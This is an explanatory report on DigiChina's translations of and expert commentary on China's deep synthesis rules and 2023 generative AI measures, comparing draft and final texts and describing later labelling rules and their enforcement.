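# DigiChina on China's deep synthesis rules and the 2023 generative AI measures

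## What DigiChina is and which texts it translated

China regulates AI-made text, images, sound and video largely through rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator of online content and data. Its Deep Synthesis Provisions have been in force since 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and it includes deepfakes. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC first published drafts of both for comment, the deep synthesis draft on 28 January 2022 (the "2022 draft") and the generative AI draft on 11 April 2023 (the "April draft"). DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translated each draft into English within a week, then collected specialists' reactions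 to the April draft in *How Will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023).

### The project and how it works

Since 2017, DigiChina has translated Chinese primary sources on technology policy and added context and expert opinion. It is based in the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Graham Webster, the editor-in-chief, co-founded the project at New America, a US think tank, and brought it to Stanford in 2019, according to *Graham Webster*, his biography at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). DigiChina began publishing new work on its Stanford website in March 2021 and moved its older translations there that October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021).

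Webster explained the project's purpose in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election. He said a lot of information about China's technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese, but people in Washington often claim that nobody can know what China is doing because it is all secret. By then more than 40 people had contributed, including professors, students, think-tank scholars and industry analysts, and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. Hwang's *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* announced a $250,000 grant for the project and described it as a collaboration of volunteer translators and subject experts.

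The pages for the two drafts each name the translators, list Webster as editor, and acknowledge another English version, by China Law Translate, which the editors consulted. The full Chinese text appears below the translation, so readers can check the English, where small wording choices can change what a rule seems to cover. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the April draft, Article 2 applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products "and to" the provision of services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also be read as a single condition, covering only those who develop or use such products in order to serve the public in China. Helen Toner, one of the translators, wondered in the forum whether the draft was really meant to cover research, and her doubt may come partly from the English wording.

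In a DigiChina forum, the editors put a question to invited specialists, who each answer in a few paragraphs under their name and job title. The specialists do not rebut one another or write a joint conclusion. DigiChina (2023) ran a forum in January on whether China's "tech crackdown" had ended, and promised to add further replies as they came in.

### How a CAC rule comes about

DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the 2022 draft reprints the CAC's account of how it prepared the draft, in Chinese only, below the English text. By that account, CAC staff studied the technology at companies, research institutes and universities, and looked at how other countries regulate it. They held seminars with technical and legal experts to test the structure and main provisions, and then wrote the draft.

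A public notice then gives the text and the ways to send comments. One example is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The public had about a month to comment in both cases, and comments on the April draft closed on 10 May 2023.

The CAC then revises the text, adopts it at an internal "office meeting", secures the agreement of other agencies and publishes it as an order. The order at the start of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) records these steps for the rules on recommendation algorithms. The CAC adopted the rules on 16 November 2021, the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator approved them, and the heads of all four bodies signed on 31 December. The rules took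 effect on 1 March 2022. The time between draft and final text varies. It was ten months for the deep synthesis rules, which were adopted on 25 November 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algorithm design measures in Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis*. It was three months for the generative AI measures, which the US Air Force's Air University says were released on 13 July 2023.

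The finished text is a departmental rule, which belongs to the lowest of the four levels of Chinese law described in China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?*. The Constitution is the highest level. The second is laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. The third includes administrative regulations, judicial interpretations and military regulations, and the fourth includes departmental rules and local legislation. According to the summary of the Legislation Law in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, a department may make rules only in accordance with laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Both drafts are consistent with this hierarchy. They use the penalties in existing laws where those laws provide any, and the 2022 draft applies unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

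Both sets of rules name the same three laws as their basis:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets security duties for networks and online services, and it confirmed the CAC as the primary regulator of online content, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 governs the handling of data in general, with stricter duties for data that matter more to national security or the public interest.
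- The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, requires companies to give notice, obtain consent and collect no more personal data than a stated purpose needs, in the summary that Caroline Meinhardt gave in DigiChina's forum.

### Algorithm filing and the security assessment

The same two procedures appear in both sets of rules, and the CAC created neither for generative AI. In their original form, they apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means services that could sway public opinion or move people to act.

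Algorithm filing comes from the recommendation algorithm rules. Under Article 24, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the final text, a provider of such a service has ten working days from launch to file through an online system. It must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to make public. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, or to refuse and explain why if the materials are incomplete. The provider must display the number on its website or app with a link to the public entry. It must also report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

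On paper this is registration rather than a licence, since the only stated ground for refusal is an incomplete file. In DigiChina's forum, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, described a more demanding procedure in which developers have to carry out security assessments and disclose how they trained their algorithms. Article 24 does not list training information, so developers presumably include it in the self-assessment report. Sheehan's broader point was that the CAC can attach the same filing system to each new regulation, which saves time when a new technology appears. In a later study, he called the registry a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

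The security assessment dates back to rules for online news services that took effect on 1 December 2017, which DigiChina translated as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). A news provider that added a technology with the power to influence opinion had to assess it before use and then request an official assessment, which the authorities had 45 working days to complete.

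A year later the CAC extended the duty well beyond news. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the new regulations, by Rogier Creemers, shows how wide the test is. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, streaming and mini-apps, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could incite people to "specific activities". Five events trigger an assessment:

- the launch of such a service, or of a function that brings an existing service within the test;
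- new technology that substantially changes the service's influence on opinion or mobilisation;
- marked growth in users with the same effect;
- the spread of unlawful or harmful information that existing safeguards failed to stop;
- a written demand from the authorities.

The provider does the assessment itself or hires a third party. The assessment covers, among other things, the provider's security staffing, verification of users' identities, logs of what users do and post, handling of complaints, and arrangements for helping regulators and police. The regulations also list "losing control over social mobilization" as a risk to guard against. The provider submits the report to the local CAC office and the police before launch if a new service or technology triggered the assessment, and within 30 working days in other cases. Officials review the report on paper. They can order a new assessment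 or inspect the company, and provincial authorities bring in experts for services with major risks.

So in 2018, "security assessment" meant mostly self-inspection backed by official review. The April draft cited this procedure by name but directed the assessment to the national CAC, a large change that a reader who knows only the phrase could easily miss.

### What DigiChina published on the two sets of rules

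DigiChina's work on deep synthesis and generative AI runs from early 2022 to August 2023:

- **4 February 2022:** a translation of the 2022 draft by Creemers, a co-founder of DigiChina who teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands.
- **31 January 2023:** an issue of the newsletter by Tianyu Fang and Webster with an item on regulating synthetic media, three weeks after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect.
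- **12 April 2023:** the newsletter announcement of a translation of the April draft by Seaton Huang, Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers, whose names the page gives in randomised order.
- **19 April 2023:** the forum on the April draft, with nine statements by ten people.
- **23 August 2023:** a forum of five contributors on a draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. DigiChina's *Forum* accompanied DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of that draft, a guest contribution that the organisation Concordia AI arranged and DigiChina did not edit.

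For the April forum, DigiChina asked what the draft meant for China's AI market, whether companies could comply and still offer compelling services, and what the draft added to existing rules. All four translators of the draft also wrote statements, so the forum drew on people who knew the text closely but was not an independent reading of it. Three of the other contributors worked at US think tanks or as DigiChina student editors, and two were lawyers at Covington & Burling.

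The sixth, Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was in Beijing in 1996 when China began blocking foreign news sites. Toner disclosed that she sat on OpenAI's board. No contributor gave an affiliation with a Chinese AI company or a Chinese agency.

DigiChina did not translate the final Deep Synthesis Provisions. An editor's note on its page for the 2022 draft refers readers to China Law Translate's version. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces that version as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*. The English text of the Interim Measures in circulation is also from China Law Translate, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which was online by 28 July 2023. No DigiChina translation of the Measures turned up. DigiChina's newsletter archive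 has no entry between 12 April and 23 August 2023, and its home page, which includes work up to December 2025, shows no such translation, though neither page is a full catalogue.

For the earlier recommendation algorithm rules, DigiChina translated both the draft and the final version, and Webster listed five changes between them, including the removal of a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Readers of the two later sets have to compare the versions themselves, using translations by different translators. For example, DigiChina's April draft has "Socialist Core Values" and "annotation rules", while the China Law Translate text of the Interim Measures that AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reprints has "Core Socialist Values" and "tagging rules", although the CAC changed neither term.

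## The deep synthesis rules: labels, identity checks and filing

In its note on the 2022 draft, the CAC also explained why it wanted rules on deep synthesis. A Communist Party plan for 2020 to 2025 had called for regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and criminals were using deep synthesis to defame people or impersonate them for fraud.

### What the 2022 draft required

Article 2, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), covers technology that generates or edits:

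- text, including changes of style and question-and-answer dialogue;
- voices, including text-to-speech;
- music and other sound without speech;
- faces and body movements in images or video;
- other features of images or video, for example by repairing a picture;
- virtual settings, such as three-dimensional models of a place.

Question-and-answer dialogue brings chatbots within the rules, and Matt Sheehan later criticised the resulting overlap with the generative AI rules.

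A provider would have to verify each user's real identity and refuse publishing services to anyone who had not passed the check (Article 9). It would review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand, and keep a database of features that help identify unlawful or harmful content (Article 10). It could warn users who broke the rules, limit their access or close their accounts.

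If a service could significantly edit faces or voices, Article 12 required separate consent from the person shown or heard. Zhong Lun's *China's Draft Legislation on Deep Synthesis Technologies*, a law firm's summary, treats obtaining this consent as the provider's job. But the Chinese text only required the provider to prompt the user, who then had to inform the person and obtain consent. A short clause in the same article required providers to handle training data lawfully and properly, keep it secure and follow the rules on personal information. The clause had no requirements on copyright, accuracy or bias.

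The draft required two kinds of label. Article 13 required providers to add a mark that did not interfere with use and to keep logs, so that they could recognise and trace content made with their service. Article 14 also required a label that the public could see or hear, such as a spoken notice in a synthetic voice recording. This applied to imitations of human writing or speech, synthetic or altered people, immersive scenes, and any other service that generated content or changed it significantly. Providers of other services only had to offer a labelling function.

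Every provider had to complete algorithm filing within ten working days of launch. Officials could fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,600 to 16,000 US dollars at the time) if it refused to correct a violation or the case was serious. This fine applied only where existing laws had no penalty. It did not cover breaches of the articles on prohibited content, identity checks, consent and training data, or filing. Officials would punish those breaches under other rules.

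### What changed in the final text

The CAC adopted the Deep Synthesis Provisions on 3 November 2022, according to the order at the start of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). The date of 25 November, which Digital Policy Alert gives for adoption, is the date on the order, which the ministers for industry and public security also signed. These are the main differences from the draft:

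| Subject | 2022 draft | Deep Synthesis Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Organisations, including those giving technical support (Art. 2) | Organisations and individuals; "technical supporters" are a separate category (Art. 23) |
| Image generation | Not named (Art. 2) | Named (Art. 23) |
| Identity checks | No method given (Art. 9) | Phone number, identity number, organisation code or state online identity service (Art. 9) |
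| Content review | Inputs and results (Art. 10) | The same, plus reports to the authorities (Art. 10) |
| Consent for faces and voices | "Significant" editing, with exceptions in other laws (Art. 12) | All editing functions, no exceptions stated (Art. 14) |
| Training data | Lawful handling, security, personal information (Art. 12) | Security and personal information (Art. 14) |
| Traceable mark | Provider must be able to recognise and trace content (Art. 13) | Mark and logs remain, without that stated aim (Art. 16) |
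| Visible label | All services of the listed kinds (Art. 14) | Only where they might confuse or mislead the public (Art. 17) |
| Unlabelled content | Provider must stop its spread until it has a label (Art. 15) | No equivalent |
| Removal of labels | No rule | Prohibited for everyone (Art. 18) |
| Filing | All providers (Art. 19) | Providers with public opinion or social mobilisation capacity, and technical supporters (Art. 19) |
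| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 22) | No amounts; existing laws apply (Art. 22) |

The new category of technical supporter matters to companies that sell models to app makers. Under the draft, such a company was a provider, so on a literal reading it would have had to verify the identity of people it never dealt with. Under the final text, it must manage its training data, prompt for consent, review its algorithms, assess the security of face and voice tools, and file. The company that runs the service must handle identity checks, content review and labels.

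The China Law Translate version of Article 19, which AGORA reprints, makes the filing duty look broader than it is in Chinese. Its second paragraph covers "service providers and technical supporters", which would require every provider to file. The Chinese paragraph names only technical supporters. They must file "with reference to" the first paragraph, and it is unclear whether this includes a supporter whose customers have no capacity to sway opinion.

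The first public list had 41 algorithms. Cai's *China publishes white list of deep fake providers to preserve national security* called the companies on it "approved suppliers", although the Provisions require a filing. A later batch added 487, including some from the US computer maker HP, according to Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. By 2025, generative AI services made up 67.3% of all registrations and technical support for generative AI made up a further 20%, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

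Removing the fines does not necessarily make the final text milder. Violations now carry the penalties prescribed by the relevant law, with heavier punishment for serious consequences. Under Article 21, the authorities can also make a service suspend new registrations or updates if they find a larger security risk.

### Example: a face-swapping app

Suppose one company runs an app that puts a face from a user's photo into a film clip, and another supplies the model.

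Under the draft, both companies are providers, and they must assess the tool's security themselves because it edits faces. The app checks the user's identity at registration. When the user uploads a friend's photo, the app reviews the photo, prompts the user to get the friend's consent, and reviews the finished clip. The clip gets a traceable mark and a visible label in a prominent position. If the company later finds a copy without the visible label, it must stop that copy from spreading. Both companies must file within ten working days of launch, whatever the app's size or purpose.

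Under the final text, the app company still checks identities, reviews photos and clips, and adds the traceable mark. Whether it must also add a visible label depends on the clip. A realistic clip of the friend in a film could mislead people, so it needs a label. A face on an obvious cartoon may not need one, in which case the app only has to offer a labelling function. The Provisions contain no test for confusion, so the company has to decide at first whether a clip could mislead people. Filing depends on how people use the app. An app with a public feed of clips very probably has the public opinion capacity that triggers filing, while a private editing tool has a better case for not having to file. The model supplier has its own filing duty but does not label the clips.

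Companies filed algorithms of this kind. A Shenzhen company registered the face synthesis algorithm of the Doupai app, which changes faces in users' pictures into other identities. Global Times described it among the first 41 algorithms filed.

### Webster's view and the censorship objection

When the Provisions took effect in January 2023, Webster argued on Twitter that "the world can learn from China's early and proactive attempt" (quoted in Mollman (2023), *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*). He acknowledged that China's political system and its government's goals differ from those of many other countries, but argued that observers abroad would see how such rules work in practice and how they affect businesses. He told the Wall Street Journal that China was learning about the technology's effects along with everyone else but was moving faster to mandatory rules and enforcement,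 a remark repeated in IAPP's *China's deepfake regulation takes effect Jan. 10*.

An obvious objection is that the same rules serve censorship. Mollman noted that the ruling party directly controls major media groups and that Reporters Without Borders ranks China near the bottom for media freedom. Much in the Provisions supports the objection. They require services to keep to the "correct political direction", and the activities they prohibit include illegal ones that harm the country's image. A mark that helps the police trace a fraudster's video would also help them trace a satirical clip of a politician, and the provider already knows who the user is.

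Later campaigns also targeted content other than fraud. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator acted against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas and portrayals of revolutionary figures, and seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos within a week, according to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*.

Webster's argument holds up well for the visible label, because another country could adopt it without the political content rules. The traceable mark is harder to separate from surveillance, because its usefulness depends partly on identity checks and logs.

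### The labelling measures of 2025

For more than two years, the rules on labels gave little detail on where a label should go or what a mark should contain. The CAC and three other agencies added that detail in measures issued in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives the text in Chinese and English. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect the same day and includes examples of labels.

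The measures build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions. They require a visible label for the services in Article 17 of those provisions, so the article's condition about confusing the public also applies. Text needs a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or in the interface around it. A video needs one on its opening screen and around the player. Downloaded and copied files must also carry the label.

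The embedded label puts the Article 16 mark in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. It identifies the content as synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a content number. The agencies also encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms that distribute content have a new duty to check it, with three possible results:

- If the metadata identify the content as synthetic, the platform tells the public that it is.
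- If the metadata contain no label but the user declares the content as AI-made, the notice is that it may be synthetic.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The measures set no fines of their own and again refer to existing laws.

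### Compliance and enforcement

Large companies added labels quickly. In the first days of September 2025, Zhipu AI's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global (2025). Four months after the labelling rules took effect, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading social media platforms had put notices on over 220 million items, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these state news agency figures without a count of unlabelled content. Xinhua also cited researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University who said that tracing responsibility in one fake news case took 12 hours instead of the usual 72, but a single case is weak evidence of a general improvement.

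The same report describes an open trade in label removal, with basic tools selling for 9.9 yuan (about 1.4 US dollars). Sellers strip metadata, convert files repeatedly and repost them across platforms. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, written after about ten months of enforcement, found that platforms miss AI videos and wrongly flag human creators' work. Some AI companies sell output without a watermark as a premium feature. The exception for users who ask for unlabelled content may allow this, although the embedded label should remain.

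Li (2026) reports in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* that the first major enforcement action that the authorities disclosed came in February 2026. Platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). The CAC's examples, in Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), include invented fires, a video of a dog rescuing a baby at a railway station, and New Year greetings for sale from face-swapped celebrities. The CAC also acted against sellers of label removal tools. A day later, the social media platform Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI posts that their creators had not labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*).

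In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng, had failed to label AI content effectively. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reported that local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the official statement gave no details of the penalties, so it is hard to judge how serious the consequences of failing to label are for a large company.

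The largest enforcement totals cover more than labeling violations. By September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had removed over 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Its targets included false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the total does not show how many items lacked a label. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) attributes those figures to the campaign's second phase. The first phase, which began in April, removed another six million items and took action against about 14,000 AI products.

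China has continued to extend labelling duties to particular formats. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama (a series of very short episodes) has needed a notice in a prominent place, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

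## The generative AI measures: what changed between April and July 2023

When the CAC published the April draft, the Deep Synthesis Provisions had been in force for three months and already covered chatbots. In DigiChina's forum, Helen Toner picked out two important additions in the draft: demanding rules on training data, and responsibility for everything a model produces when other companies' software sends it requests through a programming interface (API).

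The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the final text on 23 May 2023, 13 days after comments closed, according to the order it published with the text. Six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the Interim Measures that July. The final text weakened, narrowed or dropped most of the draft's duties, but made a few stricter.

The table follows the wording of DigiChina for the draft and of the China Law Translate version in AGORA for the final text.

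| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of products, "and to" public services (Art. 2) | Services to the public; research and internal use excluded (Art. 2) |
| Responsibility for outputs | Provider is "producer of the content", including through APIs (Art. 5) | Provider is producer of "online information content"; APIs still included (Arts. 9, 22) |
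| Accuracy of outputs | "Shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must "ensure" veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase them (Art. 7) |
| Assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion or social mobilisation capacity (Art. 17) |
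| Real-name checks | Required (Art. 9) | No clause |
| Profiling of users | Prohibited (Art. 11) | No clause |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Measures to protect all users (Art. 10) | Measures to protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Prohibited outputs | Filter, and retrain "within three months" (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, correct and report; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Information on training data | "Necessary information" as regulators require (Art. 17) | Explanations to regulators during inspections (Art. 19) |
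| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws have no penalty (Art. 20) | No amounts (Art. 21) |
| Services from abroad | No separate clause | CAC can have access blocked (Art. 20) |

### Scope and the translation of Article 2

Toner was unsure whether the draft covered research because its articles seemed to contradict each other. In DigiChina's English translation, Article 2 included research, which she thought would be ambitious and unusual, but all the later articles were about providers of products and services.

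The contradiction disappears if the Chinese sentence contains one condition instead of two. The sentence has two verb phrases separated by a comma: 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品 ("research, develop or use generative AI products") and 面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务 ("provide services to the public within the PRC"). No word for "and" joins them, and a single particle, 的, after the second phrase turns both into one description of the people the rules apply to. The natural reading is that the draft covered those who developed or used generative AI in order to serve the public.

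Two Chinese law firms translated it that way. Han Kun's note, *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023), uses the phrase "to provide services to the public". Zhong Lun's bilingual note on the draft uses "when they become services to the general public", and adds that the draft may not apply to internal use or scientific research.

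The final text supports this reading. A new paragraph in Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or apply generative AI and have not provided services to the public, and it uses the same construction, with a comma, no "and" and a single 的. The two phrases there have to form one condition, or the paragraph would exempt every developer. DigiChina's "and to" therefore probably made the draft look broader than the CAC intended, and on this point the July text clarified the scope more than it narrowed it. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* called "to the public" an important addition, but the draft already contained those words.

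The new paragraph settled the matter for research and for tools that a company uses only internally, but it left "the public" undefined. In the forum, Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan had asked whether the term meant only consumers, which would leave out services for businesses. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) repeated the article when it answered an official question about scope, and gave no definition. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports internal use and the supply of the technology between organisations. The opinion is useful guidance but not a rule. In a follow-up on her law firm's blog, Inside Privacy (2023), Luo expected case-by-case decisions until regulators gave more guidance.

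The exclusion ends when a service opens to the public. The developer then becomes a provider, and Article 7 makes it responsible for the data it used in training.

### Responsibility for outputs

Toner called the draft's rule on APIs "appealingly simple". European Union policymakers had been puzzling for months over how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that build on it, whereas Article 5 made the developer responsible for all content. She objected that developers should answer for some problems but not for those that come from a client's choices, such as how it designs an app or restricts its users. She wondered whether the provision would survive the consultation.

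The July measures largely kept the April draft's approach to who is responsible for content. Companies that offer a model through an API are still providers, and providers are still responsible as content producers. The new term, "producers of online information content", comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, whereas the draft's term had no legal definition. But Sun and Zeng find that the new term fits generative AI poorly, because the 2019 rules use it for those who create, copy or publish content, and a chatbot's answers depend on what its users ask.

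The final text does place some duties on users. Article 4 now covers using generative AI as well as providing it, and Article 9 requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, expect providers to transfer compliance risks to users through these agreements. Sun and Zeng are more cautious, because Article 9 leaves the provider responsible whatever the agreement contains. The agreements may still help with Toner's problem, because the definition of a user includes organisations and a model supplier can therefore set conditions for a client's app.

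### "True and accurate" content

Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected to the accuracy requirement for two reasons. First, language models learn patterns from text that contains both accurate and inaccurate information, and they do not learn to tell the two apart. Second, the draft did not define truth, so it was unclear whether an incomplete answer, which can do as much harm as a false one, would break the rule. Matt Sheehan added that the requirement made sense for language models but not for AI-generated images.

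The Interim Measures address the first objection by requiring effort instead of a result. Providers must take "effective measures", based on the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. The reference to the type of service also helps with images. Chen's second objection still applies because the Measures define neither accuracy nor reliability.

Article 4 still prohibits false information, although the wording in the final text is "fake and harmful information". The final list of prohibited content omits content that may upset the economic or social order and adds content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, so the political limits did not loosen along with the accuracy rule.

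### Retraining and reporting

Luo and Dan listed the three-month deadline among the draft's practical challenges. Duan and colleagues explained that this is difficult because a company may not be able to identify where a prohibited answer came from, or to retrain the model to stop producing it.

The final text has no deadline and applies to illegal content rather than anything that fails to meet the measures' requirements. Article 14 still includes retraining, which it calls "model optimization training", as a way to correct the problem.

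The same article adds reporting duties. A provider must tell the authorities about illegal content it finds. If users engage in illegal activities through the service, the provider must also keep records and report the activities. The draft only required providers to suspend or terminate service to such users, though on wider grounds that included spam and breaches of business ethics. A provider can now start by warning users or limiting their functions.

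### Training data and disclosure

Article 7 of the draft prohibited training data containing content that infringed intellectual property rights. Toner called this requirement somewhat opaque, because developers scrape much of their data from the web and its copyright status is unclear. She could imagine strict rules pushing Chinese teams to build better filtering tools, which might eventually give them an advantage, but she thought they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. Caroline Meinhardt also thought the draft called large-scale web scraping into question.

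The final article's copyright rule forbids providers from infringing other people's rights, but no longer requires them to guarantee that a dataset contains no infringing content. The article does not address whether training on a copyrighted work without permission is an infringement. The rule on personal information, which requires consent or another legal basis, is almost unchanged. Foundation models, the general models on which companies build services, must now come from lawful sources too. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in another Han Kun note, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, say that in practice providers should keep a ledger of their data sources that covers legality and ownership.

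Meinhardt had also asked how companies could handle requests to correct or remove personal information, and how they could promise to make such changes in their training data. The final text does not solve this problem, and Article 11 adds requests to access, copy and supplement personal information.

Meinhardt read the draft as requiring providers to give users details of the training data. Article 17 of the draft covered information that could influence users' trust or choices, but it left the details to regulators and did not specify who would receive the information. Article 19 of the final text requires providers to explain their training data, annotation rules and algorithms to regulators during inspections, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. (The English version in AGORA refers to the "models" of the training data, but the Chinese word is 规模, "scale".) Users get only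 a general promise, in Article 4, of measures to increase transparency.

For inspections, the draft asked companies to describe their data and algorithms. Sun and Zeng think the final measures are stricter in this respect, requiring companies to provide the actual data and algorithms. The final article on inspections requires explanations and "necessary" technical and data support, which could mean providing less than Sun and Zeng suggest.

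### Security assessment and filing

The draft required a security assessment and algorithm filing for every generative AI service offered to the public. Duan and colleagues concluded that the draft treated all such products as capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising society. Seaton Huang expected that companies would have more work to do before each release, and noted that the cybersecurity company QiAnXin was already exploring services to help them.

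The final text restores the original test, so a service without that capacity needs neither procedure. It also omits the instruction to submit the assessment to the national CAC. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noticed that it drops the word "before" as well. This has little effect on the security assessment, which the 2018 regulations already require before a new service that meets the test launches, but it matters more for algorithm filing, which can happen after launch.

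The test is so broad that it is hard to judge from the text how many services fall outside the Measures. By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the Measures had required all of them to file or some had filed as a precaution.

### Duties that survive in other rules

The Interim Measures have no real-name clause, but the Deep Synthesis Provisions still require identity checks, including for chatbots. Jia and Wang's conclusion that users could now technically remain anonymous is therefore true only of the Interim Measures. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, also warned that providers might have to verify identities under other rules. These duties may grow, because a draft amendment to the general rules on internet services would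 require providers to verify users' account information dynamically, according to Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*.

The draft prohibited profiling users based on their inputs and usage, and prohibited passing inputs to others unless another law provided otherwise. The final text has no direct replacement for the profiling ban, though the Personal Information Protection Law still regulates profiling. The final text also prohibits only "illegally" passing inputs to others, which Duan and colleagues think leaves providers more room to use inputs to improve their models.

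The final text also drops a separate ban on generating discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex, but keeps the general rule against discrimination in Article 4. The draft's Article 4 already listed eight protected characteristics, which Jia and Wang overlooked when they thought the final text had greatly lengthened the list. The final article adds health and drops the Chinese word for race (种族), but keeps the one for ethnicity (民族). AGORA's English text still has "race". The list is open-ended in both the draft and the final text, so the omission may have little effect.

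Both texts require labelling by reference to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Breaches of existing laws still carry the penalties in those laws. Where no law sets a penalty, such as for poor annotation rules, officials can issue a warning, publish criticism or order a correction. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, but they can no longer terminate it or impose a fine under the Measures.

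### Support for development and services from abroad

The final text expands the draft's one short article on state support for AI to three, and adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the measures' legal basis. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that varies with the type and level of the service. Articles 5 and 6 promote cooperation between companies and research institutions, shared computing power, platforms for training data and the opening of public data. These are statements of policy and give companies no right to computing power or data. Article 16 authorises other ministries to regulate generative AI in their own fields, so a provider may have to deal with more regulators than under the draft.

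Luo and Dan had asked whether the draft covered foreign providers that did not target the Chinese market. Under the new Article 20, the CAC tells other bodies to take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking access. Inside Privacy notes that the Measures do not explicitly prohibit people or companies in China from using foreign services, and that Article 20 does not give regulators the power to audit a foreign provider.

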